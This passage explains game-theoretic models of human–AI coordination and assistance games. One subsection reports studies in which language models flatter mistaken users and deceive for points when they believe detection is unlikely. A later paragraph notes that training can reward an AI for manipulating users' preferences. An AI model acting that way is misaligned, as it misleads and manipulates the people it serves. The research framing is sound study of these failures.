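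With two actions, only the difference between their payoffs matters. Against the agent that hunts stag 90% of the time, a human with β = 1 hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.6</sup>), or about 65%. With β = 5, it is 95%. Mistakes also become rarer as the payoff difference grows.

That is only the human's response, and in equilibrium the agent's strategy has to fit the human's too. Suppose the agent always best-responds. If it always hunted stag, a human with β = 1 would hunt stag 73% of the time. Stag becomes worthwhile for the agent only at 75%, so the agent would switch to hare. In the only equilibrium, the agent always hunts hare and the human hunts stag about 5% of the time, by mistake.

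The stag equilibrium exists only if β is at least ln 3 (about 1.10). Slight noise in the human's choices can therefore eliminate the better equilibrium, even though both players know the payoffs and would prefer it. At β = 2 the equilibrium still exists, and the human hunts hare 12% of the time. The human's expected payoff falls only from 4 to 3.88, but the agent's falls to 3.52 because it hunts stag alone whenever the human hunts hare.

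Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a QRE depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β estimated in one task may therefore predict poorly in another where a point is worth more or less to the person.

### Reasoning a limited number of steps ahead

In QRE, the human knows how the agent behaves and still sometimes picks the worse action. In level-k reasoning, people instead best-respond to a mistaken belief about their partner's behavior. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds as if their partner were level-0, a level-2 player as if their partner were level-1, and so on.

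In the stag hunt, a level-1 human expects the agent to hunt stag half of the time and therefore makes the risk-dominant choice, hare. A level-2 human expects the agent to hunt hare and so also hunts hare, as do players at every higher level. The agent's actual rate of 90% does not affect these choices. Level-k theory does not require beliefs to match behavior, so it is not an equilibrium concept in the usual sense. It is most plausible when people have little experience with their partner.

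In the preferred-option game, a level-1 human expects a payoff of 1 from A and 0.5 from B, so they choose A. A level-1 agent chooses B for the same reason, so the two mismatch and get nothing. A level-2 agent expects the human to choose A and chooses A too, which gives a level-1 human their favorite outcome. If both are at level 2, each chooses the other's favorite option and they mismatch again.

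This suggests that an AI agent should reason one step further than its human partner. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) tested the idea with human participants. Each person played a medic or a firefighter, with an AI agent in the other role. In each of 90 rounds, each player chose one of two rooms in a burning building, and the number of victims they rescued depended on both choices. Sometimes it was best to go to the same room, and sometimes to split up.

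The agents used a model of how people learn from remembered experiences. The level-1 agent learned which rooms yielded rewards and ignored its partner. The level-2 agent used a copy of the level-1 model to predict its partner's choice, then chose the best room given that prediction. In simulations without people, pairs with one agent at each level did better than pairs at the same level, especially when the partners had to split up.

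The advantage disappeared when the agents teamed with people. Among the 194 participants whose data Seow and colleagues analyzed, teams with a level-2 agent scored 0.64 on average and teams with a level-1 agent scored 0.65, on a scale from the worst available payoff to the best. Teams with a random partner scored 0.54, and teams with an optimal partner scored 0.86.

The experimenters hid the agent's choices from participants so that people would have to play like level-1 players, but the level-1 model still predicted at most 65% of their choices. Fitting the model to each individual raised this to 80%, and the level-2 agent then did better in simulated replays of the rounds where partners had to split up. However, the replays used recorded human choices, which could not change in response to a different partner. An agent can apparently assume the right level of reasoning and still fail because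 its model of how the person learns is too crude.

### Weighing losses more than gains

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people compare each outcome with a reference point, such as what they expected or already have. Losses count for more than equal gains, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point. With the standard parameters, a gain of *x* has value *x*<sup>0.88</sup>, and a loss of *x* has value −2.25*x*<sup>0.88</sup>.

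People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common formula for this is

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>,

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Suppose the human in the stag hunt takes the guaranteed 3 from hunting hare as the reference point. Hunting stag then means either gaining 1 or losing 3, and the loss is worth about −5.9. If the agent hunts stag 90% of the time, the human weights the gain by 0.71 instead of 0.9 and the loss by 0.17 instead of 0.1. Stag is worth 0.71 − 0.17 × 5.9, or about −0.3, while hare is worth 0. The human therefore hunts hare, and would switch only if the agent hunted stag at least 94% of the time.

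In the mixed equilibrium, the agent's probability of hunting stag rises from 75% to 94%, because it has to keep the human indifferent. The human's probability stays at 75%, because it depends on the agent's payoffs.

With prospect-theory preferences, some games have no Nash equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium needs players who are willing to randomize, but someone with these preferences may like a random mixture of two equally good actions less than either action alone. Waldner and colleagues therefore use an "equilibrium in beliefs", which Phillip Leclerc described in a 2014 dissertation. Its probabilities describe what each player believes about the other, as in Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, but here that interpretation guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

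### Simulated humans in two coordination games

Waldner and colleagues ran their simulations in March 2026 without any human participants, and say that they did not intend to predict human behavior. They used three types of player:

- an AI learner, which estimates the payoff of each of its actions from experience;
- a "learning human", which also learns from experience but applies prospect theory when it chooses;
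- an "aware human", which knows the payoff table, has prospect-theory preferences and does not learn.

Each simulation ran for 50,000 rounds. The researchers tried three reference points for the simulated humans: a running average of their own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's payoffs, and the payoff they expected.

Their stag hunt was milder than the one above. Two stag hunters got 3 each, two hare hunters got 1 each, and when the players chose differently, the hare hunter got 2 and the stag hunter got 0. Hunting stag was therefore worthwhile whenever the partner was at least 50% likely to hunt it too. When players had no memory of earlier rounds, two AI learners always ended up hunting hare. An AI learner and a learning human ended up hunting hare when the reference point was the expected payoff, and stag with the other two reference points.

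Prospect theory changed the learning human's action in only about 0.4% of rounds, even in the pairing where it had the most effect, so the results don't show that loss aversion helps players cooperate. Another difference between the two learners could explain the results just as well. The learning human kept track of what its partner was likely to do, while the AI learner tracked only the payoffs of its own actions.

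In the preferred-option game, each player got 3 for matching on its own favorite and 2 for matching on the other's. When players had no memory, the aware human reached its preferred equilibrium against every learner. Like a Stackelberg leader, it reasoned that the opponent's best response is always to match, so it expected 3 from its favorite and 2 from the alternative. It therefore chose its favorite in every round, and the learners discovered that insisting on their own favorite earned them nothing.

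This worked because the aware human never changed course. The result didn't depend on prospect theory, since any player who preferred 3 to 2 would have made the same choice. When two aware humans met, each waited for the other to give way, and both got 0 in every round.

With two of the reference points in this game, the learning human gave way to the AI learner in about 90% of rounds. In the remaining 10% it held out and both players earned nothing, so its average payoff was about 1.8, less than the 2 it would have received by always giving way. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the difference between two options seems small when both are far above the reference point.

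When players could remember the last two rounds, the result sometimes depended on which player the program listed first. The game is otherwise the same for both players, so this probably reflects details of the learning algorithm more than human preferences.

### Best-responding to the least wrong model

Sometimes people keep making a mistake because their experience seems to confirm it. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe players who can consider only a limited set of models of the world, which may not include the true one. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, which include only the models from that set that best fit the outcomes they see.

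They measure fit by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the true probability of outcome *y* after action *x*, let *Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability according to model θ, and let σ(*x*) be how often the player takes action *x*. The misfit of the model is

*K*(σ, θ) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> σ(*x*) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *Q*(*y*|*x*) ln[*Q*(*y*|*x*)/*Q*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*)].

This is zero if the model is correct for every action the player takes, and large if the model gives a low probability to outcomes that happen often. Because the formula weights each action by how often the player takes it, the player's behavior affects which model seems best.

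Suppose the AI agent hunts stag 90% of the time on routine tasks and 50% of the time on difficult ones, and the two are equally common. The human sees what the agent does but assumes it behaves the same way on all tasks. The best-fitting single probability is the average, 70%, which is below the 75% threshold, so the human always hunts hare and gets 3. Someone who could tell the tasks apart would hunt stag on the routine ones and get an average of 3.3.

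One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticizes students. Performance varies at random and feedback has no effect on it, so a better performance tends to follow an unusually bad one. The instructor doesn't know about this regression to the mean and credits the criticism for the improvement. The instructor cares about the student's next performance, but dislikes criticizing good work or praising bad work.

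Measure performance in standard deviations from the average, and suppose dishonest feedback lowers the instructor's utility by twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above the average, which is 81% of them. An instructor who understood the situation would criticize 50%. The mistaken instructor believes that criticism improves the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise worsens it by 1.43. More experience doesn't correct these beliefs, because they are the estimates that best fit the data within the instructor's model. For the same reason, someone who scolds a chatbot after its worst answers could come to believe that scolding works.

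A wrong model does not always lead to a wrong choice. In another example, people decide how hard to work under a progressive income tax. Those who mistake their average tax rate for the rate on their next dollar work more than is best for them. But people who wrongly think the rate on the next dollar is the same at every income still make the right choice, because their estimate is correct at the income they actually earn.

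Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if players who learn by Bayes' rule settle into stable behavior, they settle into one of these equilibria. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that later work reached the same conclusion for many problems with a single short-sighted decision maker. Neither result guarantees that behavior will settle. The theory also assumes, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, that only the outside analyst considers that the players' models might be wrong. Real people sometimes notice that their predictions keep failing and look for a better explanation.

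### When the AI agent has the wrong model

The definition also applies when the mistaken player is an AI. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

In their model, an AI agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and then receives approval or disapproval. The agent assumes that if agreeing earns approval with probability θ, correcting must earn it with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. Let *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> be the true approval rates for sycophantic and honest answers, and let *s* be the share of the time that the agent agrees. The best-fitting value of θ is

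θ\* = *s* *p*<sub>S</sub> + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>).

The agent prefers to agree if θ\* is above 0.5 and to correct the user if it is below.

Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 80% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria, although honesty earns more approval. Which one the agent reaches depends on how often it agrees. If it agrees more than 75% of the time, it will infer from its own data that agreeing is better.

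The table shows what the formula implies for four pairs of approval rates.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with the wrong model | Agent with the correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 40% | 60% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on its habits | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

In the last row, whichever action the agent takes usually fails, so it infers that the other is better. An agent with the correct model is reliably honest as long as honest answers earn more approval than sycophantic ones. The mistaken agent is reliably honest only if users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones.

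Xu and colleagues tested this on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the two approval rates across a ten-by-ten grid and had each model make 50 choices in a row, showing it its ten most recent results each time. The models were consistently honest roughly where the theory predicts. They switched choices most often when both approval rates were low. When both were high, the rate of sycophancy varied widely between runs.

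These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. An agent that repeats whatever was just approved and switches after disapproval would produce much the same pattern without any model of the user. The experiment changed only the models' input text, not their weights, so it is indirect evidence about how sycophancy arises in training.

A second experiment concerned deception. Models earned 10 points for honesty and 100 for successful deception, and lost 100 if caught, so deception scored higher on average only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%. Models whose instructions made them overconfident about this risk deceived nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to get caught, while models with pessimistic instructions almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should shape an agent's beliefs as well as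 its rewards. This seems reasonable, but the experiment may mostly show that language models follow their instructions even when the evidence contradicts them.

The analysis so far assumes that the user's approval rates are fixed. A real user might notice the flattery and start to discount it, which would change the rates the agent learns from.

### Describing joint play without explaining the errors

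*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) proposed correlated QRE as a way to predict how often each combination of actions occurs, without trying to explain where errors come from. Correlated QRE modifies correlated equilibrium, in which a player never gains by disobeying the shared signal, by allowing some disobedience to be profitable.

Let ρ(*h*, *a*) be the probability that the human plays *h* and the agent plays *a*. The human's gain from playing *h*′ whenever the signal recommends *h* is

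*R*(*h* → *h*′) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> ρ(*h*, *a*)[*u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*′, *a*) − *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*)].

In a correlated equilibrium, a player's expected gain from deviating from a recommended action is never above zero. In a correlated QRE, it can be as high as a "slack" γ<sub>*h*</sub>, with a separate slack for each action of each player. Many distributions usually meet these relaxed obedience constraints, so Zhao and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σρ ln ρ, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow.

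For any given slacks, exactly one distribution has the highest entropy among those that meet the constraints. At least one distribution meets them, because every Nash equilibrium does. The constraints are linear, so a blend of two distributions that meet them does too. If two different distributions tied for the highest entropy, an equal blend of them would have higher entropy than either, which is a contradiction.

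In the stag hunt with no slack, this method predicts that both players hunt stag 43% of the time, both hunt hare 28% of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 29% of the time. If each player's slack for stag is at least 0.5, it predicts that all four combinations are equally likely. A statistical rule for choosing among distributions makes the prediction unique, which is convenient for an analyst but doesn't explain why two players would reach the predicted distribution.

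Zhao and colleagues first tested correlated QRE on published data from twelve two-by-two games, in which 108 groups of eight people played 200 rounds. Its average KL divergence from the observed frequencies was 0.0040, 56.9% lower than logit QRE's 0.0093. Nash equilibrium's was 0.0847, so most of the improvement over Nash comes from allowing errors at all, which logit QRE already does.

The comparison also favors correlated QRE because it has four adjustable slacks in these games, while logit QRE has only β. The observed frequencies contain just three independent numbers. A version of correlated QRE with a single slack had a divergence of 0.0072, about 23% lower than that of logit QRE. Some of the apparent correlation may also come from averaging across groups. If one group mostly played one combination and another group a different one, their average would look correlated even if nobody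 had coordinated.

In play between AI agents, six OpenAI models made 201,600 decisions. Correlated QRE fitted these data 3.0% better. The models answered separate requests with no shared signal, so this small advantage probably reflects the extra parameters rather than real coordination.

Logit QRE did better on the human–AI data, with an 11.1% lower divergence. But nobody in this dataset played against an AI agent. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of human choices in the published experiment by the frequencies of the models' choices. If people chose "up" 60% of the time and a model chose "left" 30% of the time, the dataset lists "up, left" 18% of the time. This makes the two players' choices independent by construction, as logit QRE assumes. The people had also played many rounds against other people, while the models made one-shot decisions with no history.

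All of these fits are in-sample, meaning that the researchers scored each model on the same data they had fitted it to. Correlated QRE also fitted better in most of their games with more actions or a third player, but those games involved only AI agents. The results show that correlated QRE can describe many patterns of play, but not that it can predict what a person and an AI agent will do together.

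### Which model for which purpose

Logit QRE is a sensible default when people know the payoffs and have some experience with the agent. It has one parameter and describes human play much better than Nash equilibrium does. Level-k reasoning is more useful for first encounters, when people have to guess what an unfamiliar agent will do. Prospect theory suits choices between a safe option and one that could bring a loss, if the analyst can identify people's reference point. Berk–Nash equilibrium suits errors that persist despite plenty of feedback. Correlated QRE is mainly useful for summarizing joint behavior, especially where the players share a signal.

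Different human errors can look the same, which makes it hard for an AI agent to decide how to respond to them. If the agent hunts stag 90% of the time and the human keeps hunting hare, the agent can't tell from this alone whether the human distrusts it, dislikes the risk or is averaging over different kinds of tasks.

The AI could learn more by telling the human how often it hunts stag on the current type of task. A level-1 human who believed this would switch to stag, and so would a human who had been averaging over tasks. The loss-averse human in the earlier example would not, because the AI's rate of 90% is still below their threshold of 94%. They might switch if a failed stag hunt led to a smaller loss. A noisy human with β = 1 would already be hunting stag about two-thirds of the time, and the information would have little effect on that rate.

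The models also differ in whether hunting hare is a mistake by the human's own standards. In QRE, level-k reasoning and the Berk–Nash example, the human wants a higher expected payoff and fails to get it. A loss-averse human also earns fewer points on average, but may care more about avoiding the bad outcome than about the average. Whether loss aversion is a bias here depends on whether the human's goal is to maximize points, which we cannot infer from their choices alone.

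## What if only the human knows the goal?

An AI agent cannot tell a human's mistake from an unusual preference unless it knows the human's goal. In an assistance game, the agent receives the same payoff as the human but does not know the goal at first, so it must learn the goal to do well.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave these games their name and standard definition. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behavior, assuming that they act optimally and ignore the observer. This assumption leaves out much of what people do when they want someone to learn. For example, a person teaching someone to make coffee might show them where the spare coffee is, even though the quickest way to make a cup skips that step.

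### One payoff, visible to one player

At the start of an assistance game, chance draws a goal θ from a prior distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which then stays fixed. At each step *t*, the human takes an action *h*<sub>t</sub>, the agent takes an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and both receive the reward *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>; θ), where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the current state of the world. The optimal joint policy is the pair of policies that maximizes

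*J*(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>AI</sub>) = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>; θ)].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the agent's can depend only on what it has observed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a game in which a human and an agent make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

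A human who ignores how the agent will respond makes two of whichever item they prefer, and an agent that expects this makes 90 more of the same item. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so the human loses 0.02 by making one of each. But the agent responds by making 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

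Although the game doesn't reward communication directly, the human teaches because the agent's later work counts toward the human's payoff, and the agent learns because its own payoff depends on θ.

The researchers also simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn goals and no human participants. The robot inferred goals better from demonstrators who visited several rewarding areas than from those who went straight to the best one. It learned most when it assumed the demonstrator's choices were somewhat random. When it assumed perfect behavior, too many goals fit the same path, and when it assumed completely random behavior, it could learn nothing from the path.

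### Why an equilibrium may not be optimal

An optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing strategy alone, the other would gain equally, so the original pair would not have been optimal.

An equilibrium is not always the best pair of strategies. Suppose the agent interprets two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who knows this will make two paperclips to get 90 staples. Neither player gains by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but the human's own two items are usually the wrong kind. The expected total falls from about 69.3 to 68.3. The loss is small because the agent makes most of the items, but a human who expected the agent to make more of the same item would get 90 of the wrong one.

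Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw the goal. They concede that this is unrealistic because nobody can program the human to follow the plan.

### Planning for two players at once

To compute an optimal pair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. The coordinator gives the agent an action and the human a rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision maker who cannot see everything. The coordinator only needs to track the current state and the probability of each goal, so an optimal agent can base its actions on these alone.

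However, the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of goals. A human with three actions and six possible goals has 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 rules to choose from. If the agent also has three actions, the coordinator must consider 2,187 combinations at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this. Because the human knows the goal, the algorithm can calculate the human's best action for each goal, given any plan the agent might follow. It then searches only the agent's three actions. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With more recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The method also works if the human makes errors,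 such as those described by the logit formula.

In one solution, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. Waiting would waste a turn if the human were cooking alone, but here the agent can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup.

Some assistance games remain hard even with faster planning. The agent can give only one response to each human action, so if there are more goals than actions, it has to choose which goals to serve well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can be as hard as picking a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff in every game.

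They also give learning algorithms whose average payoff approaches that guarantee over many rounds. The human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, much like the slow leader and fast follower studied by Zrnic and colleagues. But the guarantee requires the human to run an algorithm too, so it does not cover ordinary users.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *AssistanceZero*. They fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to best-respond to it. The assistant helps build houses in Minecraft without seeing the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> designs. The human model combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions. Working with this simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179.

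Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

This is good evidence that an agent can help people without knowing their goal, but it does not show that the pair reached an equilibrium, because the human model stayed fixed while the assistant trained. The training reward also came from the blueprint, and many everyday requests have nothing comparable.

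### The limits of reading actions literally

How much an action reveals depends on why the agent thinks the human chose it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze this with a hierarchy of four imagined players, similar to level-k reasoning:

- H0 is a human who acts as if working alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who expects the robot to be R1 and chooses actions with its response in mind.
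- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the human is H2.

In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, starting with the human. The "wide" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The team gets 2 points if both blocks fit the goal, 0 if only one does, and −2 if neither does.

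If H0 wants the wide shape, the block has to go at the side. If H0 wants the tall shape, either position is fine, so R1 assumes that H0 chooses each half the time. Let *b* be the robot's prior belief that the goal is the wide shape. By Bayes' rule, after the human places a block at the side, R1's belief becomes

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

R1's belief in the wide shape can't rise above this in one step. Assuming a more careful human wouldn't raise this limit, because the formula already assumes one who never makes mistakes.

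Suppose *b* is 0.2. A block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape to only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain that the goal is the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The human gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever *b* is below 1/3, because 2*b*/(1 + *b*) is then below 1/2.

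### How teaching removes the limit

H2 chooses by predicting how R1 will respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the logit formula to add some noise to R1's choice of actions. With *b* = 0.2 and β = 1 for the robot, H2's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Human's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 places a block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. R3 knows this, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the goal is the wide shape, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. The two positions were equally good for someone building the tall shape alone, but R3 now infers a different goal from each.

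The code depends on the small chance that R1, the imagined literal robot, makes a useful mistake. If R1 never made errors, it would complete the tall shape whatever the human did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either position. As the chance of a useful mistake shrinks, H2's preference weakens, and the human has to choose more precisely for the signal to stay clear.

How much R3 learns from H2's move also depends on how often H2 errs. If H2 chooses by the logit formula with β = 1, the payoffs in the table imply that a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to only 31%, and R3 still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5, the belief rises to 71%, and it would reach 100% only if H2 never erred.

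For perfectly rational players, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning yields an optimal equilibrium under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signal, meaning that H2 never considers the same action best for two different goals. Signaling must also leave the team able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game meets neither, because three actions cannot distinguish every value of θ and making one of each item usually lowers the human's reward a little.

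The need for separate signals rules out many realistic tasks. In the Minecraft game, for example, a player has just over 20,000 possible actions, far too few to identify one of 10<sup>400</sup> designs in a single step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave tasks that need several steps of signaling to future work.

Their validation used only calculations for the block game, in which they varied the prior and how noisy each player was. As the human became more rational, the literal robot's belief leveled off at 2*b*/(1 + *b*), while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. The calculations confirm the mathematics, but there were no human participants, so they don't show whether people would use the code.

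### What if the human isn't teaching?

A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, can misinterpret someone who is simply doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that a literal robot with a teaching human always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human.

Write *U*(human, robot) for the shared payoff. The ranking is

*U*(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ *U*(teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, pragmatic).

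The proof has one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help. By definition, the teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help. The human doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as teaching is no worse than ignoring the robot.

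In the block game with *b* = 0.2 and no noise in the actual choices, the pairs complete the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Teaching human** | 80% | 100% |
| **Literal human** | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot fails when a literal human who wants the tall shape happens to place a block at the side.

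A designer can choose the robot but not the human, so the theorem doesn't settle which robot to build. The better choice depends on how much the pragmatic robot gains with people who teach, how much it loses with people who don't, and how common each group is. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. If *b* were 0.05, more than 89% would have to teach, because the robot would be making a risky inference about a rare goal.

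Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the outcome. Someone who wants the wide shape can get it from the pragmatic robot by placing a block at the side, but no action can get it from the literal robot. This argument is good if people know the code or can learn it, but weaker for a first-time user who wants the tall shape and accidentally asks for the wide one.

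The evidence from real people is mixed. Milli and Dragan reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved through a grid whose colored tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for themselves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and received that learner's points as a bonus. The robots were only algorithms, used afterward to infer from recordings of the participants which tiles were safe.

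As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal humans than the literal robot did with teaching humans. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the humans followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

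One reason is that people told to teach don't all teach as the model predicts. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. Simulating this mixture of people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of people might not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behavior better and still infer goals worse. The model may improve only on actions that already reveal the goal, because no other goal could explain them, while getting worse at interpreting ambiguous actions.

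Malik and colleagues found more encouraging results in a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two robots, one that interpreted their actions as teaching and one that did not. The first succeeded significantly more often when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. Ten participants preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot was which, so the study mostly shows what can happen when people know how a robot will interpret them. Designers of pragmatic robots should probably tell users how the robot will interpret their actions.

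### A known prior, one human and a stable goal

The standard assistance game assumes that the agent's prior includes the true goal. If it doesn't, Bayes' rule can never raise that goal's probability above zero, and the agent attributes the evidence to some other goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. If the robot has no concept of distance from the person, it learns something she did not mean. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this, because the robot compares its hypotheses with each other without considering that all of them could be wrong.

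One proposal is that a robot should learn less from a correction that none of its hypotheses about the goal explains well. In a study with people and a physical robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. The safeguard is useful, but a robot that ignores a correction it doesn't understand still isn't doing what the person wants.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes this objection further by arguing that if some human values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can rank them, there is no true payoff function for the agent to discover. This seems a serious concern for an agent that must weigh a person's career against their family life, though a minor one for an agent that builds a house from a blueprint.

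With several humans, the shared payoff no longer gives everyone a reason to be honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) considers a robot that watches people work and then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. Each person may gain by acting out a false preference to pull the robot toward their favorite option, but to do so they have to do work that they value less. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch et al., 2020) shows that people reveal their preferences if they get a large enough share of the total reward through their own work. The incentive to be honest may therefore weaken as the robot takes over more of the work.

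Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also allow the goal to change every round, provided that the sequence is fixed before play begins. Their guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each goal in response to earlier play. For example, suppose there are three possible goals and the human has only two signals. The best fixed code would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds, but the adversary can always pick a goal that the players have at most a 50% chance of communicating. This example shows a limit on what can be guaranteed, not how assistance usually goes, because real preferences are not chosen to defeat an assistant.

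If the agent can influence the human's goal, a shared payoff gives it a reason to help only after someone has decided which of the human's preferences count. Suppose the agent can serve the human's current tastes for a payoff of 5, or first persuade the human to want something easier to provide, which the human values at 2 now but would value at 9 once persuaded. Persuasion is the better choice under the new preferences but the worse one under the current preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods, including some for recommender systems, can reward an AI for influencing its users in this way.

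## Which of several equilibria do a human and an unfamiliar AI agent reach?

A person and an AI agent can share a goal, both know what it is, and still fail because each plays its half of a different equilibrium. People who work together often avoid this through conventions, such as which of two cooks chops and which plates the food. AI agents can also develop conventions, but with their training partners, which are often copies of themselves.

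A team can score poorly because its members fail to settle on the same plan, which is a problem of equilibrium selection, or because they carry out a shared plan badly or too slowly, which is a problem of skill. The score alone doesn't show which problem a designer needs to fix.

### Why self-play creates private conventions

Suppose a person and a delivery robot meet in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to its own right or left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and get 1 point each. Otherwise they block each other and get 0.

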